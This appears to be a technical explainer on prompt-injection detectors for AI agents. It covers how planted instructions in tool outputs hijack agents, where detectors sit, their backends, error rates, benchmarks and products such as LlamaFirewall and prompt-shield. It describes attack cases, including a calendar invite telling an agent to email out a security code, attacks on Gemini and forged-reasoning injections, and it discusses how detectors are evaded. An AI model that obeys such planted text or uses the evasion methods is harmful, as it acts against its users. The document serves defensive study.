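# Prompt-injection detectors for AI agents: where they sit, how they are connected, and how attackers evade them

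## How injected text reaches an agent and what a detector does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email search, a calendar or a web browser, which it can call while working on a task for a user. Much of what those tools return was written by other people, such as the sender of an email or the author of a web page or calendar event. In an indirect prompt injection, one of these third parties plants instructions in the content for the agent to follow. A prompt-injection detector is a component, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that judges whether something the agent reads or does shows such an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes detectors as the easiest defence to deploy, since adding one requires no change to the agent or its underlying model.

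### One task through the agent loop

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample task in which a user asks how many appointments fall on a certain day and wants a summary of their descriptions. The model's context is all the text it receives before choosing its next step. At the start, it holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is a function name with arguments, and ordinary software runs it. The calendar returns a list of records, each with a title, a time and a description. The agent's software appends that list to the context, and the model processes the full context again to produce either another call or a final answer.

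*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into six steps, two of them optional. The step that matters for injection is the last, where the tool output joins the context and becomes input to the next decision.

Now suppose one of the day's events is an invitation from an attacker. Its description field contains an instruction to find a security code in the user's mailbox and email it to an outside address. The attacker wrote only that field and did not touch the user's request, the agent or the calendar software. The attack succeeds if the model searches the mailbox and sends the email rather than just writing the summary. Each of those calls would run with the user's own permissions.

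This has worked on a commercial product. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to attack Google's Gemini assistants, planting instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. An ordinary question about upcoming meetings was enough to trigger the instructions. Their 14 scenarios included deleting events, starting a video stream of the user, and opening the windows and switching on the boiler in an apartment. They told Google in February 2025, and Google responded with classifiers that look for injections, stricter handling of web links, and a request for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions.

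### Why position in the context is not enough

The agent's software puts the event description inside tags that mark it as tool output and separate it from the user's words. The model may still follow instructions inside those tags.

The model receives tags and content as one sequence of text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database can separate commands from values so that a value never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that engineers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

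Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the tags have little effect on how a model internally represents the source of a text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whose text it is processing. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only from the tags. Then they wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in tool tags. Across four open models, the probes still gave the text a 76–88% probability of being the user's and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's.

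This confusion also correlated with attack success. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command fixed and varied only the framing around it. The success rate rose from 2% among the attempts that the probe rated least like user text to 70% among those it rated most like it. Because the command was fixed, the difference is hard to attribute to what the attacker asked for. However, framing might also influence a model in other ways, and the four probed models are mid-sized.

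The position of injected text within a document also affects how often an attack succeeds. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that instructions at the end of external content succeeded more often than those at the beginning or in the middle. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same pattern in tool outputs. This doesn't help the defender, because an attacker who controls a whole field can usually choose where in it to write.

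A model that ignored everything in tool outputs would fail at some harmless tasks. One in AgentDojo is to pay a bill stored in a file, which requires the agent to act on the file's contents. A detector therefore has to distinguish instructions that serve the user's task from those that replace it, rather than treat every imperative sentence as an attack.

### Where a detector can sit

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function that takes the agent's state at step *t* and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the retrieved text contains malicious instructions. The state consists of the user's task and, for each step so far, the text retrieved, the model's reasoning and the action it chose. In practice, most detectors receive only part of this state, and their position determines which part.

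A check on the user message runs before the model receives the request. In the calendar task it has nothing to detect, because the request is harmless and the hostile text is still in the calendar. This check is suited to detecting attacks by the user, or attacks in text that the user pastes in without reading.

The tool-result gate examines each tool output before it enters the context. At this point the attacker's text is present in full and the model has not yet processed it, so the system can still drop the output, stop the task or attach a warning. However, Microsoft points out in introducing its Agent Control Specification that classifiers often receive isolated text, with no information on which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read. A sentence asking the reader to forward a report by Friday could be an injection or part of a normal email, and the sentence alone may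 not be enough to tell which.

Some agents also keep notes between sessions. Nassi and colleagues distinguish poisoning the current conversation from poisoning long-term memory, where the attacker's text can affect later sessions. A detector can check a note before the agent stores it, when the source may still be available, but the note may be the model's paraphrase and no longer contain the attacker's wording. A detector can also check notes when the agent reads them, which gives the system a second chance to catch text it missed earlier. By then the note's origin is probably lost, unless the software stored it with the note. Neither check has access to later requests that the note may affect, but the check on reading can use the current request if the developer supplies it.

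An action check examines a proposed tool call before the call runs. In the example, the proposed call would send an email to an unknown address in a session where the user asked for a summary of appointments. The check can flag that call without access to the event description. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action check that uses only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the company deliberately withholds tool outputs from it. An action check misses harm that involves no suspicious call. If the planted text merely makes the agent leave a meeting out of the summary, only a check on the final answer might detect the omission.

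The last position for a detector is the handoff, where one agent delegates work to another. A check on the outgoing instruction can compare it with what the user asked for. That comparison is harder inside the second agent because, as Anthropic explains, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and looks fully authorised. A check on the returned result guards against the second agent having read something hostile while it worked.

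Vendors divide the agent loop into different checkpoints. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists user input, tool call, tool response and final output. OpenAI's agent toolkit has checks on input, output and tool use, with human approval as a separate control. The Agent Control Specification defines eight points, including the start and end of a session, but none specifically for memory, so a developer would have to catch memory operations at the tool or model checks. Many products also have a detector interface with a fixed format for inputs and results, which lets a developer swap the detector at a given point without rewriting the agent.

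### Three kinds of backend

The backend is the part of a detector that produces the judgement, wherever the detector sits. A rule-based detector applies patterns or scoring rules that a person wrote. For example, a rule might look for a phrase telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions, or for characters that don't display on screen. Such rules run quickly, and a developer can find out exactly why one fired, but they cover only what their author thought of. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker has unlimited ways to reword the same request.

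A learned detector is a classifier trained on examples of injected and harmless text that returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The ones Liu tested have 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards and makes it practical to run them on every tool output. Learned detectors can generalise beyond exact phrases, but their scores depend on how closely the input resembles the training data, and nobody can tell from a score why the detector gave it. Many accept only 512 tokens at a time, so the software has to split a long web page into segments or discard the end. Wang, Zou and colleagues list the loss of accuracy on long contexts among the main weaknesses of existing detectors.

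An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether content contains an injection. Liu's version receives the user's request and one tool output, and must answer whether the output is pushing the assistant towards anything beyond the request. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. *AgentWatcher* also gives its judge the proposed action and a written list of rules on what counts as an injection. Its subtitle calls it rule-based, but a language model applies the rules. A judge can weigh the text against the task, which most small classifiers cannot, but it costs more per check. It is also a language model processing hostile text. Debenedetti and colleagues refused to let a model score their benchmark because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the evaluator.

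### Detection, resistance and restriction

Detection is one of three broad ways to defend an agent. Another is to train the model itself to resist injections. This training teaches the model to give system prompts priority over user messages and to give tool outputs no authority. It clearly has some effect. In a test by Ye and colleagues, a standard injection hidden in a web page got most models to leak a file in 0–2% of attempts. But when the same command came with forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to 56–70%. They conclude that models have largely memorised what known attacks look like. If so, a trained model shares some of a learned detector's weaknesses and is harder to replace.

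The other approach restricts what the agent can do, whether or not anyone notices the attack. AgentDojo includes a simple version called a tool filter. Before reading any untrusted content, the model picks the tools that the task needs and gives up the rest. To summarise a calendar, it would keep a tool for reading events but none for sending email, so it couldn't follow a planted instruction to send one. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, the filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. However, in 17% of their cases the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's, and some tasks don't allow the agent to choose its tools in advance. David C favours this general approach and passes on a rule for it: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

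The three approaches work reasonably well together, and the Gemini fixes combined two of them. A detector makes most sense where restricting the agent would prevent too much useful work, for instance when the user wants it to read mail from strangers and send replies.

### Rates, thresholds and the cost of false alarms

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected inputs that a detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. For any backend that returns a score, both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the system flags an input. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. A TPR quoted without its FPR therefore means very little, so researchers often report TPR at 1% FPR, the share of injections caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. Even this figure tends to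 overstate a detector's performance. Liu, for example, sets the threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, and acknowledges that a real deployment would have to choose it beforehand.

The evasion rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector labels harmless after the attacker alters them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the whole system to do what they wanted. The two rates can differ widely. If 30% of altered injections get past the detector and the model follows half of those, the evasion rate is 30% and the attack success rate is 15%. The gap can widen if the alterations that get an injection past the detector also make its instruction unclear to the model.

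The rarity of attacks changes what an alarm is worth. Take a detector with 80% TPR and 1% FPR, and suppose that one tool output in 1,000 carries an injection. Among 100,000 outputs there are then 100 injected ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The detector flags 80 of the first group and 999 of the second, so the share of alarms that are real is

80 / (80 + 999) ≈ 7%.

More than 90% of the alarms are false. Even with a perfect TPR, there would be 100 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% would be real. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% while leaving the TPR at 80% would raise that share to about 44%.

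False alarms also add up over a task. If a task involves 20 harmless tool outputs and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Twenty outputs per task is high by the standards of current benchmarks. The reference solutions that Liu replayed from AgentDojo produce about 3.5 outputs per task, which puts the share of tasks with a false alarm nearer 3%, though the longest AgentDojo tasks chain up to 18 calls. The formula also simplifies by treating false alarms as independent. One detector in Liu's study gives its maximum score to a bare confirmation that a password has changed. Errors like that affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but they recur every time an affected task is retried.

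The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If it drops the output or halts, the user loses the task, and Liu counts any task with a flagged harmless output as blocked. If it only adds a warning to the context, the agent can continue, but the model may also obey a real injection despite the warning.

### Benchmarks, and attacks that stand still

Four public benchmarks supply much of the test material for detectors. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs. After each test, fixed code checks the simulated accounts to determine whether, for example, money moved.

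InjecAgent, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases. In each case, the agent receives a single tool response that already contains the injection, and the benchmark tests what the agent does next. The BIPIA benchmark, by Yi and colleagues, covers question answering over emails, web pages, tables and code, plus summarisation. It has 250 attacker goals and tests how a model answers when the content contains an injection, without a chain of tool calls.

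The fourth, *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), simulates customer-service conversations in which an agent must follow company policy, and scores them by the final state of a database. It contains no attacks, which makes it a good source of harmless tool outputs for measuring false positives. To measure detection as well, Liu had to plant InjecAgent's instructions in the product names.

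The attacks that ship with these benchmarks are mostly static, meaning that their texts are fixed and written without regard to the defence under test. InjecAgent's stronger setting, for example, puts the same stock sentence in front of every instruction. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly rewords and tests the text to get it past a particular defence. The difference matters for detectors because, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add adaptive attacks. As a modest first step, they chose the best of four ready-made phrasings for each case, which raised attack success by another 10%.

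Of the 37 attack papers that Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed, 14 used automated search to optimise the injected text, while evaluations of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates. Liu's tests are also static, so Liu treats the resulting detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker but can change with the format of the tool outputs, and real web pages and documents are messier than benchmark records.

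## LlamaFirewall and prompt-shield: interchangeable detectors behind one interface

LlamaFirewall is an open-source library that runs several detectors on the messages passing through an AI agent. Meta released it in April 2025 and uses it in production. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) compares the library to Snort and Zeek, network-security tools whose users write and share their own detection rules. Its detectors, which Meta calls scanners, all share one interface.

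### Scanners assigned to message types

A developer configures LlamaFirewall by listing the scanners to run on each type of message. Meta's *Prompt Guard Scanner Tutorial* gives five types: user, system, tool, assistant and memory. Tool outputs are "tool" messages, while the agent's reasoning and proposed tool calls are "assistant" messages.

This list matters as much as the quality of the scanners. The tutorial's example assigns a scanner only to user and system messages. A developer who copied it into an agent would have no check on tool outputs, where indirect injections usually arrive.

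The scanner in the tutorial is PromptGuard, a learned detector that takes the text of one message and returns a score. The first version was designed to detect any attempt to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or imitating the formatting of a system prompt. PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters, and a smaller variant has 22 million.

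AlignmentCheck handles some of what PromptGuard 2 no longer covers. It is an LLM judge that works as an action check. It receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps (cut to a fixed length) and the latest action, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict on whether the action pursues some other goal. The prompt instructs the judge to pass doubtful cases. Chennabasappa and colleagues keep tool outputs out of the judge's input so that the attacker's text can't reach it directly. The agent's own reasoning might still repeat some of that text, so they suggest also running PromptGuard on the judge's input.

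In one recorded AgentDojo run, the user asked the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent fetched the first site and then one that the user had never mentioned. AlignmentCheck passed the first call and flagged the second, although its input contained only the request and the two calls. The checks took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds.

Other scanners look for hidden characters, personal data or insecure patterns in code the agent writes. For every scanner, the library returns a decision (allow the message, block it or ask for human review), a reason, a score and a status. A developer can scan a single message or, as Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* explains, replay a whole conversation to catch behaviour that looks wrong only over several steps.

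Adding a scanner requires a new class with a `scan` method and an extra line in the function that creates scanners. However, the sample scanner in Meta's *Adding a Custom Scanner* returns only true or false instead of the four-part result, so a shared interface makes detectors interchangeable only if the software enforces it.

### What the scanners prevent and what they cost

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the scanners on AgentDojo by replaying recorded runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Ten models had each worked through the tasks twice, once without attacks and once with a static attack planted in the tool outputs. PromptGuard scanned user and tool messages, and AlignmentCheck, running on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scanned assistant messages.

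If either scanner fired at any point, the whole run counted as flagged. A successful attack then counted as prevented, and a completed harmless task counted as a failure.

| Scanners | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Together the scanners stopped 90% of the attacks that had succeeded without them. They also lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in ten of the tasks the agents had been able to do. Most of that drop comes from AlignmentCheck. Adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck lowers the attack success rate by another 1.14 percentage points and task completion by only 0.41 points.

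The figures also indicate how far the two scanners miss the same attacks. PromptGuard let through 43% of the successful attacks and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would let through

0.43 × 0.16 ≈ 7%.

The actual share was about 10%, so the overlap is fairly small. That makes sense because one scanner examines the text and the other examines what the agent does next.

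These results probably overstate how well LlamaFirewall works. Every attack used the same template, and Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that PromptGuard alone may not suffice against more varied attacks. The scoring would also count an attack as prevented if the flag came after the harmful call, for example after the agent had sent the money.

The LlamaFirewall paper also tested different models behind AlignmentCheck. The small models Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B blocked attacks but flagged so many harmless runs that task completion fell severely. The prompt and result format stayed the same, so changing the model takes little code but can make the agent much less useful.

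### prompt-shield's tool-result gate

prompt-shield is an open-source project by an independent researcher, Thamilvendhan Munirathinam. While LlamaFirewall selects scanners by message type, prompt-shield has a gate specifically for tool outputs, and its response depends on the kind of attack found. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes the gate as a general design pattern.

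The software intercepts raw tool output before it enters the agent's context and runs a stack of detectors on it. The default prompt-shield engine loads 34 detectors, most of them narrow in scope. Some use regular expressions to match patterns in the text. One is a learned classifier, one looks for abrupt changes of writing style within a document, and another compares the text with known attacks, allowing for synonyms.

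Next, a mapping function assigns each finding to an attack family. The operator's policy then determines whether to block, flag or quote the output. Blocking keeps it out of the context, flagging passes it on with a note attached, and quoting passes it on inside a structure that marks it as data. The operator can choose a different response for each attack family or tool.

Quoting is the weakest of these against a determined attacker. It relies on the model to respect the marked boundary, and the probe tests by Ye and colleagues give little reason to expect that it will. Quoting may still be reasonable for a family with many false alarms, because the agent can read an email that was quoted by mistake.

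Munirathinam is particularly concerned about false alarms because they make the agent worse without producing an obvious error. If a gate blocks a legitimate invoice, the agent may report that it found no invoice. The gate should therefore at least tell the agent, and preferably the user, that it withheld something.

Munirathinam claims credit only for naming the pattern, not inventing it. Four research systems published between April and July 2026 check tool outputs at the same point. One, Token-Flow Firewall, reports an attack success rate of 12.5% while passing 97.4% of harmless cases.

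### Why policy refers to attack families

Suppose an operator writes a rule to block any web page on which detector `d028` fires. When the project replaces `d028`, the rule stops matching anything, and nobody gets an error message. Dashboards and alert filters that use the detector's name fail in the same way.

prompt-shield avoids this with the mapping function. It takes a detector's identifier and the evidence it found, and returns one of nine families. The operator's rule then refers to, for instance, data exfiltration on web pages. Detector names appear only in the mapping, which is a small piece of code that developers can test by itself. For a family that no detector covers, prompt-shield adds a few narrow text patterns.

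With this arrangement, an operator can replace hand-written exfiltration patterns with a classifier, or run both during a trial, by changing only the mapping. The policy, dashboards and alert routing stay the same, and old alerts remain comparable with new ones. The operator can also respond differently to families of attack that the detectors recognise well and those they recognise badly. For example, prompt-shield recognises some families much better than others.

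PromptGuard reports only that a text looks like an attack, so the mapping function cannot sort its findings by type. They would all have to go into one general family, and the operator could not set different responses to them.

Replacing a detector can also change what gets blocked while the policy stays the same, which makes the change easy to miss. If the old exfiltration detector flagged 0.5% of harmless outputs and its replacement flags 3%, the same rule to block exfiltration now blocks six times as many harmless outputs.

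### A short interface

The interface below draws on both systems and includes only what an operator needs to replace a backend and still investigate what happened.

```
check(text, source, user_task = none) returns
    verdict     "clean", "injection" or "error"
    score       a number, or none
    location    start and end of the suspect passage, or none
    family      an attack family, or "general"
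    version     the backend, model, rules and threshold in use
```

The source field should include both the message type and the tool's name, since a public web page deserves more suspicion than the company's own calendar. The agent's software has to fill in this field from its own records, because an attacker could write a false source into the text.

The user's task is optional because only some backends, mainly LLM judges, can use it.

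The verdict and score are separate because some backends return only one of them. *any-guardrail*, a library from Mozilla.ai, returns results from many detectors in a single format. According to its page on *Llama Guard*, Meta's content-safety model, this backend returns a verdict and hazard categories but no score. An application that compared the missing score with a threshold would crash or, worse, treat the text as safe.

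With the location, a reviewer can find the suspect sentence in a long document, and the gate can quote one passage instead of the whole text. Deleting only that passage is riskier, because an attacker who planted one instruction may have planted others that the detector missed.

The logged version has to cover more than the software release. prompt-shield, for example, distributes new attack signatures through a signed feed separate from its releases, so the same installation can give different results a day apart. Without that version in the log, nobody could reproduce an earlier verdict.

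Libraries differ on whether they let a detector change the text. According to Protect AI's *Adding a new scanner*, a scanner in the company's LLM Guard returns text along with a true-or-false value and a number. The returned text can be a cleaned version of the original. Scanners in Cisco's DefenseClaw, a security gateway for AI agents, can only observe and report. The interface above follows Cisco's approach because if two detectors edited the same document, one's changes could make the positions reported by the other wrong.

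AlignmentCheck doesn't quite fit this interface, because the text field could hold the proposed call but the judge also needs the agent's earlier steps. A developer could add an optional history field or use a separate interface for action checks. Either way, two detectors are interchangeable only if the agent can supply all the inputs each one needs.

The gate that calls the interface handles everything the detectors have in common:

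```
gate(text, source, user_task):
    actions = []
    for detector in detectors_for(source):
        for part in overlapping_parts(text, detector.max_length):
            result = run(detector, part, source, user_task, time_limit)
            if the run failed or timed out:
                result.verdict = "error"
            actions.add(policy(result, source))
    if actions is empty:
        return "block"
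    return strictest(actions)
```

The `strictest` function ranks the possible responses from most to least strict, for instance block, human review, quote, flag and allow. This extends LlamaFirewall's either-scanner rule to responses of different severity and determines the response when a text belongs to two families. The empty-list test catches the gap in Meta's tutorial, where tool messages have no scanner.

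### Long inputs, timeouts and failed detectors

A web page of 10,000 tokens must be split up for a detector that accepts 512 at a time. If neighbouring parts overlap by 64 tokens, the page is split into 23 parts, and any instruction of up to 64 tokens appears whole in at least one of them.

Chennabasappa and colleagues found that the larger PromptGuard 2 model takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, classifying 23 parts one after the other takes 2.1 seconds. The smaller model takes 19.3 milliseconds per part, or about 0.44 seconds for all 23. Running several parts at once would shorten both totals.

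Splitting also raises the false-positive rate, just as false alarms add up over a long task. With an FPR of 1% per part, the chance that the detector flags a harmless page is

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21%.

This estimate again treats errors as independent, so the real figure should be lower. Still, a developer needs to set the threshold on whole documents, using the highest score among the parts. Discarding the end of the page would be faster, but an attacker could then hide an instruction there.

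A gate also needs a time limit, because one slow detector can hold up the whole agent. Cisco's *Add a custom scanner* gives its sample DefenseClaw scanner 500 milliseconds. The larger PromptGuard would exceed that limit on the 10,000-token page. For remote scanners that can't respond in time, Cisco recommends a type of check that doesn't run on live requests.

It is harder to decide what to do when a detector gives no usable answer. If a DefenseClaw scanner returns malformed output, the gateway records an error and lets the content through, which is called failing open. For automated build systems that load scanners, Cisco recommends failing closed, so that an error stops the process.

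If a detector fails open, an attacker who finds text that makes it crash or time out can get past it whenever they like. Random errors would do little harm by comparison. A detector with an 80% TPR that fails at random on 2% of inputs would still catch 78.4% of injections.

Failing closed can block harmless tool outputs. If the detector fails on 2% of outputs, a task with 20 harmless ones would be blocked at least once about 33% of the time. An attacker could also trigger the same crash to stop the agent from working.

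A sensible policy therefore depends on the source of the text and on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read a calendar might continue after an error and flag it in the log. An agent that reads public web pages and can send email should block the page or ask a person. Another option is to let the text through but disable sensitive tools for the rest of the session, which keeps the agent useful while limiting what a missed injection could do.

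The small Python library *llm ffw* runs its checks in separate worker processes with time limits, so a stuck check doesn't freeze the main program. Its documentation warns that blocking known findings does not show that the returned content is trustworthy. Similarly, a "clean" result in the interface above means only that one version of one detector found nothing.

### Replaceable heads on a frozen model

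LlamaFirewall and prompt-shield allow whole detectors to be swapped. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, keeps a large model fixed and replaces only a small component on top of it.

They first trained models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters to analyse security risks, then froze the weights. When such a model processes a text, it produces an embedding at the last token, which is a list of numbers *e* that summarises the text. A classification head is a small network that turns this list into a judgement about one kind of risk:

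h = ReLU(LayerNorm(W₁e + b₁))
z = W₂h + b₂

The matrix W₁ reduces the embedding to 64 numbers. LayerNorm puts these on a common scale and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second line produces two values, one for "risk" and one for "no risk", which the software converts to a score. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a head has about 262,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the model beneath it.

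The system has five heads that check user requests, including one for prompt injection and one for attempts to steal information, and two that check the agent's responses. Each head trains separately on the frozen embeddings, so a developer can add or retrain one without changing the others' scores. Each head also covers a single kind of risk, so it can supply the family field directly.

The large model runs only once per text, however many heads use the result. On an A100, a check takes 45–57 milliseconds, compared with 3.6–7.2 seconds when the same model writes out its reasoning. When Li and colleagues increased the number of heads from 5 to 50,000, the total time rose by 9 milliseconds.

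They also put new heads on a frozen copy of Llama Guard 3, which Meta had trained for content safety. On their benchmark of user requests, the F1 score rose from 67.7% to 85.2%. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of alarms that are real. The TPR rose from 52.5% to 94.1%.

Li and colleagues present this as a substantial improvement, but their scores and the size of the benchmark imply that the FPR rose from about 2% to about 23%. The F1 score still looks acceptable because nearly half of the benchmark consists of harmful requests. In an agent where almost all tool outputs are harmless, the new heads would be unusable without a much higher threshold.

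There is also little evidence on how the heads would work at a tool-result gate. Ant Group designed the system to check user requests and agent responses, one text at a time. For the tests based on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, Li and colleagues took the injected instruction out of the tool output and presented it as a separate request, so the tests didn't measure whether the heads can detect the same instruction in the middle of a long web page.

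Because all the heads share one model, an altered text that produces a misleading embedding could fool every head at once. This is less of a risk for prompt-shield, whose detectors have less in common. Developers who switch to a better underlying model also have to retrain all the heads.

### What a score of 0.5 means

A threshold of 0.5 can mean quite different things for different detectors, even though it seems natural for a score between 0 and 1 and many examples use it.

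In some systems, a high score means the request is safer. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a judge that blocks a request when the score falls below the threshold. Cisco's sample scanner reports a confidence of 0.85 when it finds a problem and 1.0 when it doesn't, so the number measures confidence in the verdict, not danger. Meta's documentation is confusing because it calls LlamaFirewall's result a trustworthiness score, but its example gives 0.95 to an attack and 0.0 to a question about the weather.

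Other scores start out as categories. According to *any-guardrail*'s page on *Lakera Guard*, a commercial detector, the library converts the highest of several confidence levels to a number. A 0.5 produced this way is a step on a scale, so it doesn't mean that half of the texts with that score are injections.

The problem remains even when two classifiers both return probabilities. A classifier learns from a particular mix of injected and harmless examples, and its scores reflect that mix. If it is well calibrated, then

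score / (1 − score) = L × (injected examples / harmless examples),

where L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common such a text is among injections than among harmless texts. At a score of 0.5 the left side equals 1, so L is just the number of harmless training examples per injected one.

SingGuard's prompt-injection head was trained on 2.85 negative examples for every positive one, and its hazardous-response head on 1.48. A score of 0.5 from the first head is therefore nearly twice as much evidence of harm as a 0.5 from the second, though both use the same frozen model. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, a text that scores 0.5 has about a 0.3% chance of being harmful for the first head and 0.15% for the second. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so the true probabilities are even harder to estimate.

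The same threshold can also produce a different FPR on different data. At 0.5, the FPR of SingGuard's largest model with its heads works out at about 5% on the team's own benchmark of requests, but about 37% on a second set that the team adapted from five public benchmarks. The harmless items in the second set are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones, but a developer who relied on the first figure would see far more false positives than expected on data like the second set.

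So an operator who replaces a backend has to set the threshold again. The basic method is to run the new backend on harmless tool outputs from the actual agent and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 outputs, only about ten lie above the threshold, so the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Sources that differ greatly, such as emails and program code, may need separate thresholds.

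Chennabasappa and colleagues used a related method to compare PromptGuard with other detectors. They set each detector's threshold so that false alarms made the agent complete 3% fewer tasks, then compared how many attacks still succeeded. This measures false alarms by the tasks lost, which matter to users, but it requires a full set of agent runs. Before switching, an operator can also run the new backend alongside the old one for a while without letting the new one block anything.

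Once set, each backend's threshold belongs in the wrapper around that backend. The gate can then act on the verdict, and a score is never compared with a threshold meant for another backend. *any-guardrail* partly does this. According to its documentation page *Types*, applications can swap detectors without code changes because all return the same kind of result. That is useful, but swapping detectors still changes the error rates.

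### Inside the application, through a hook or at a gateway

A developer can call the interface directly from the agent's program, as in LlamaFirewall's examples. The check can then use anything the program supplies, including the user's task, the sender of an email and the current permissions. Most of the added delay is the detector's own running time, which is tens of milliseconds per segment for PromptGuard and around a second per action for AlignmentCheck.

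With direct calls, developers have to remember to add each one. If a colleague adds a new tool, or another team writes a second agent, and the code passes tool output straight to the model, the detector never receives that output.

A framework hook reduces the risk of leaving a new tool unchecked, because the framework that runs the agent loop calls the detector at the same fixed points for new and old tools. Strands Agents' *Datadog AI Guard* describes a plugin that evaluates user prompts, model responses, tool calls and tool results. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) shows how to run Meta's scanners before or after each tool call in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A hook after the call can stop hostile output from reaching the model, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

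Hooks miss whatever happens outside the framework. If the agent starts a script that downloads a page and passes it to another model, the hook may receive only the command and the final output. Developers also depend on the hooks that the framework provides. According to *Securing AI agents* (Matsuzaki, 2026), Amazon's managed Bedrock agents are easier to deploy than an agent whose loop the developer runs, but running the loop gives the developer more control over where to place the checks. The article appears on the blog of Datadog, which sells such checks, though the point holds for other products too.

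How much delay a detector adds at a hook depends on how the developer connects it. If every hook starts a new process and loads a model from disk, loading could take longer than the check. Keeping the detector running as a local service avoids reloading the model each time.

A network gateway sits between the application and the model provider. With TruthVouch, a commercial example, the developer only has to change the address where the application sends its model requests. This makes it practical to cover many applications, including those in different programming languages. TruthVouch reports a typical delay of 50–150 milliseconds per request.

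The gateway receives the messages sent to the model and the model's replies. It receives a tool's output when the application includes that output in the next request, which is early enough to stop the model from processing it. The gateway doesn't monitor the tool while it runs, and it may have no record of who wrote a document unless the application passes that on. Requests to a locally run model or to a provider's usual address bypass the gateway. An organisation can prevent requests from going straight to the provider by blocking direct connections and keeping the provider's access keys on the gateway.

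Gateways also tend to repeat scans because the application sends the full context with every model request. A simple gateway would rescan every earlier tool output at each step, so a task with 20 tool outputs would need 210 scans instead of 20. Cloudera avoids this for user messages by checking each distinct message only once. A gateway that stores verdicts should also store the detector version and discard the verdicts when it changes. If the detector uses the source or the user's task, a stored verdict is valid only for the same source and task.

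Some of the delay can overlap with other work, wherever the check runs. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, notes in a comparison made with NVIDIA that input checks can often run alongside the main model request. Output checks may have to hold back the text until they finish. In an agent, the software could send a tool output to the model and the detector at the same time, then wait for the verdict before it runs any tool call or shows any text to the user. If the detector finds an injection, the software must discard the model's reply and remove the tool output from the context so that the hostile text isn't still there at the next step.

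## Claude Code: one check on what the agent reads, another on what it does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own machine, where it can read files, run shell commands and use the network. Its first version asked the user to approve most commands. Users accepted 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic, and became less attentive as the requests accumulated. In 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which classifiers take over the approvals, and in August it made auto mode the default on most subscription plans.

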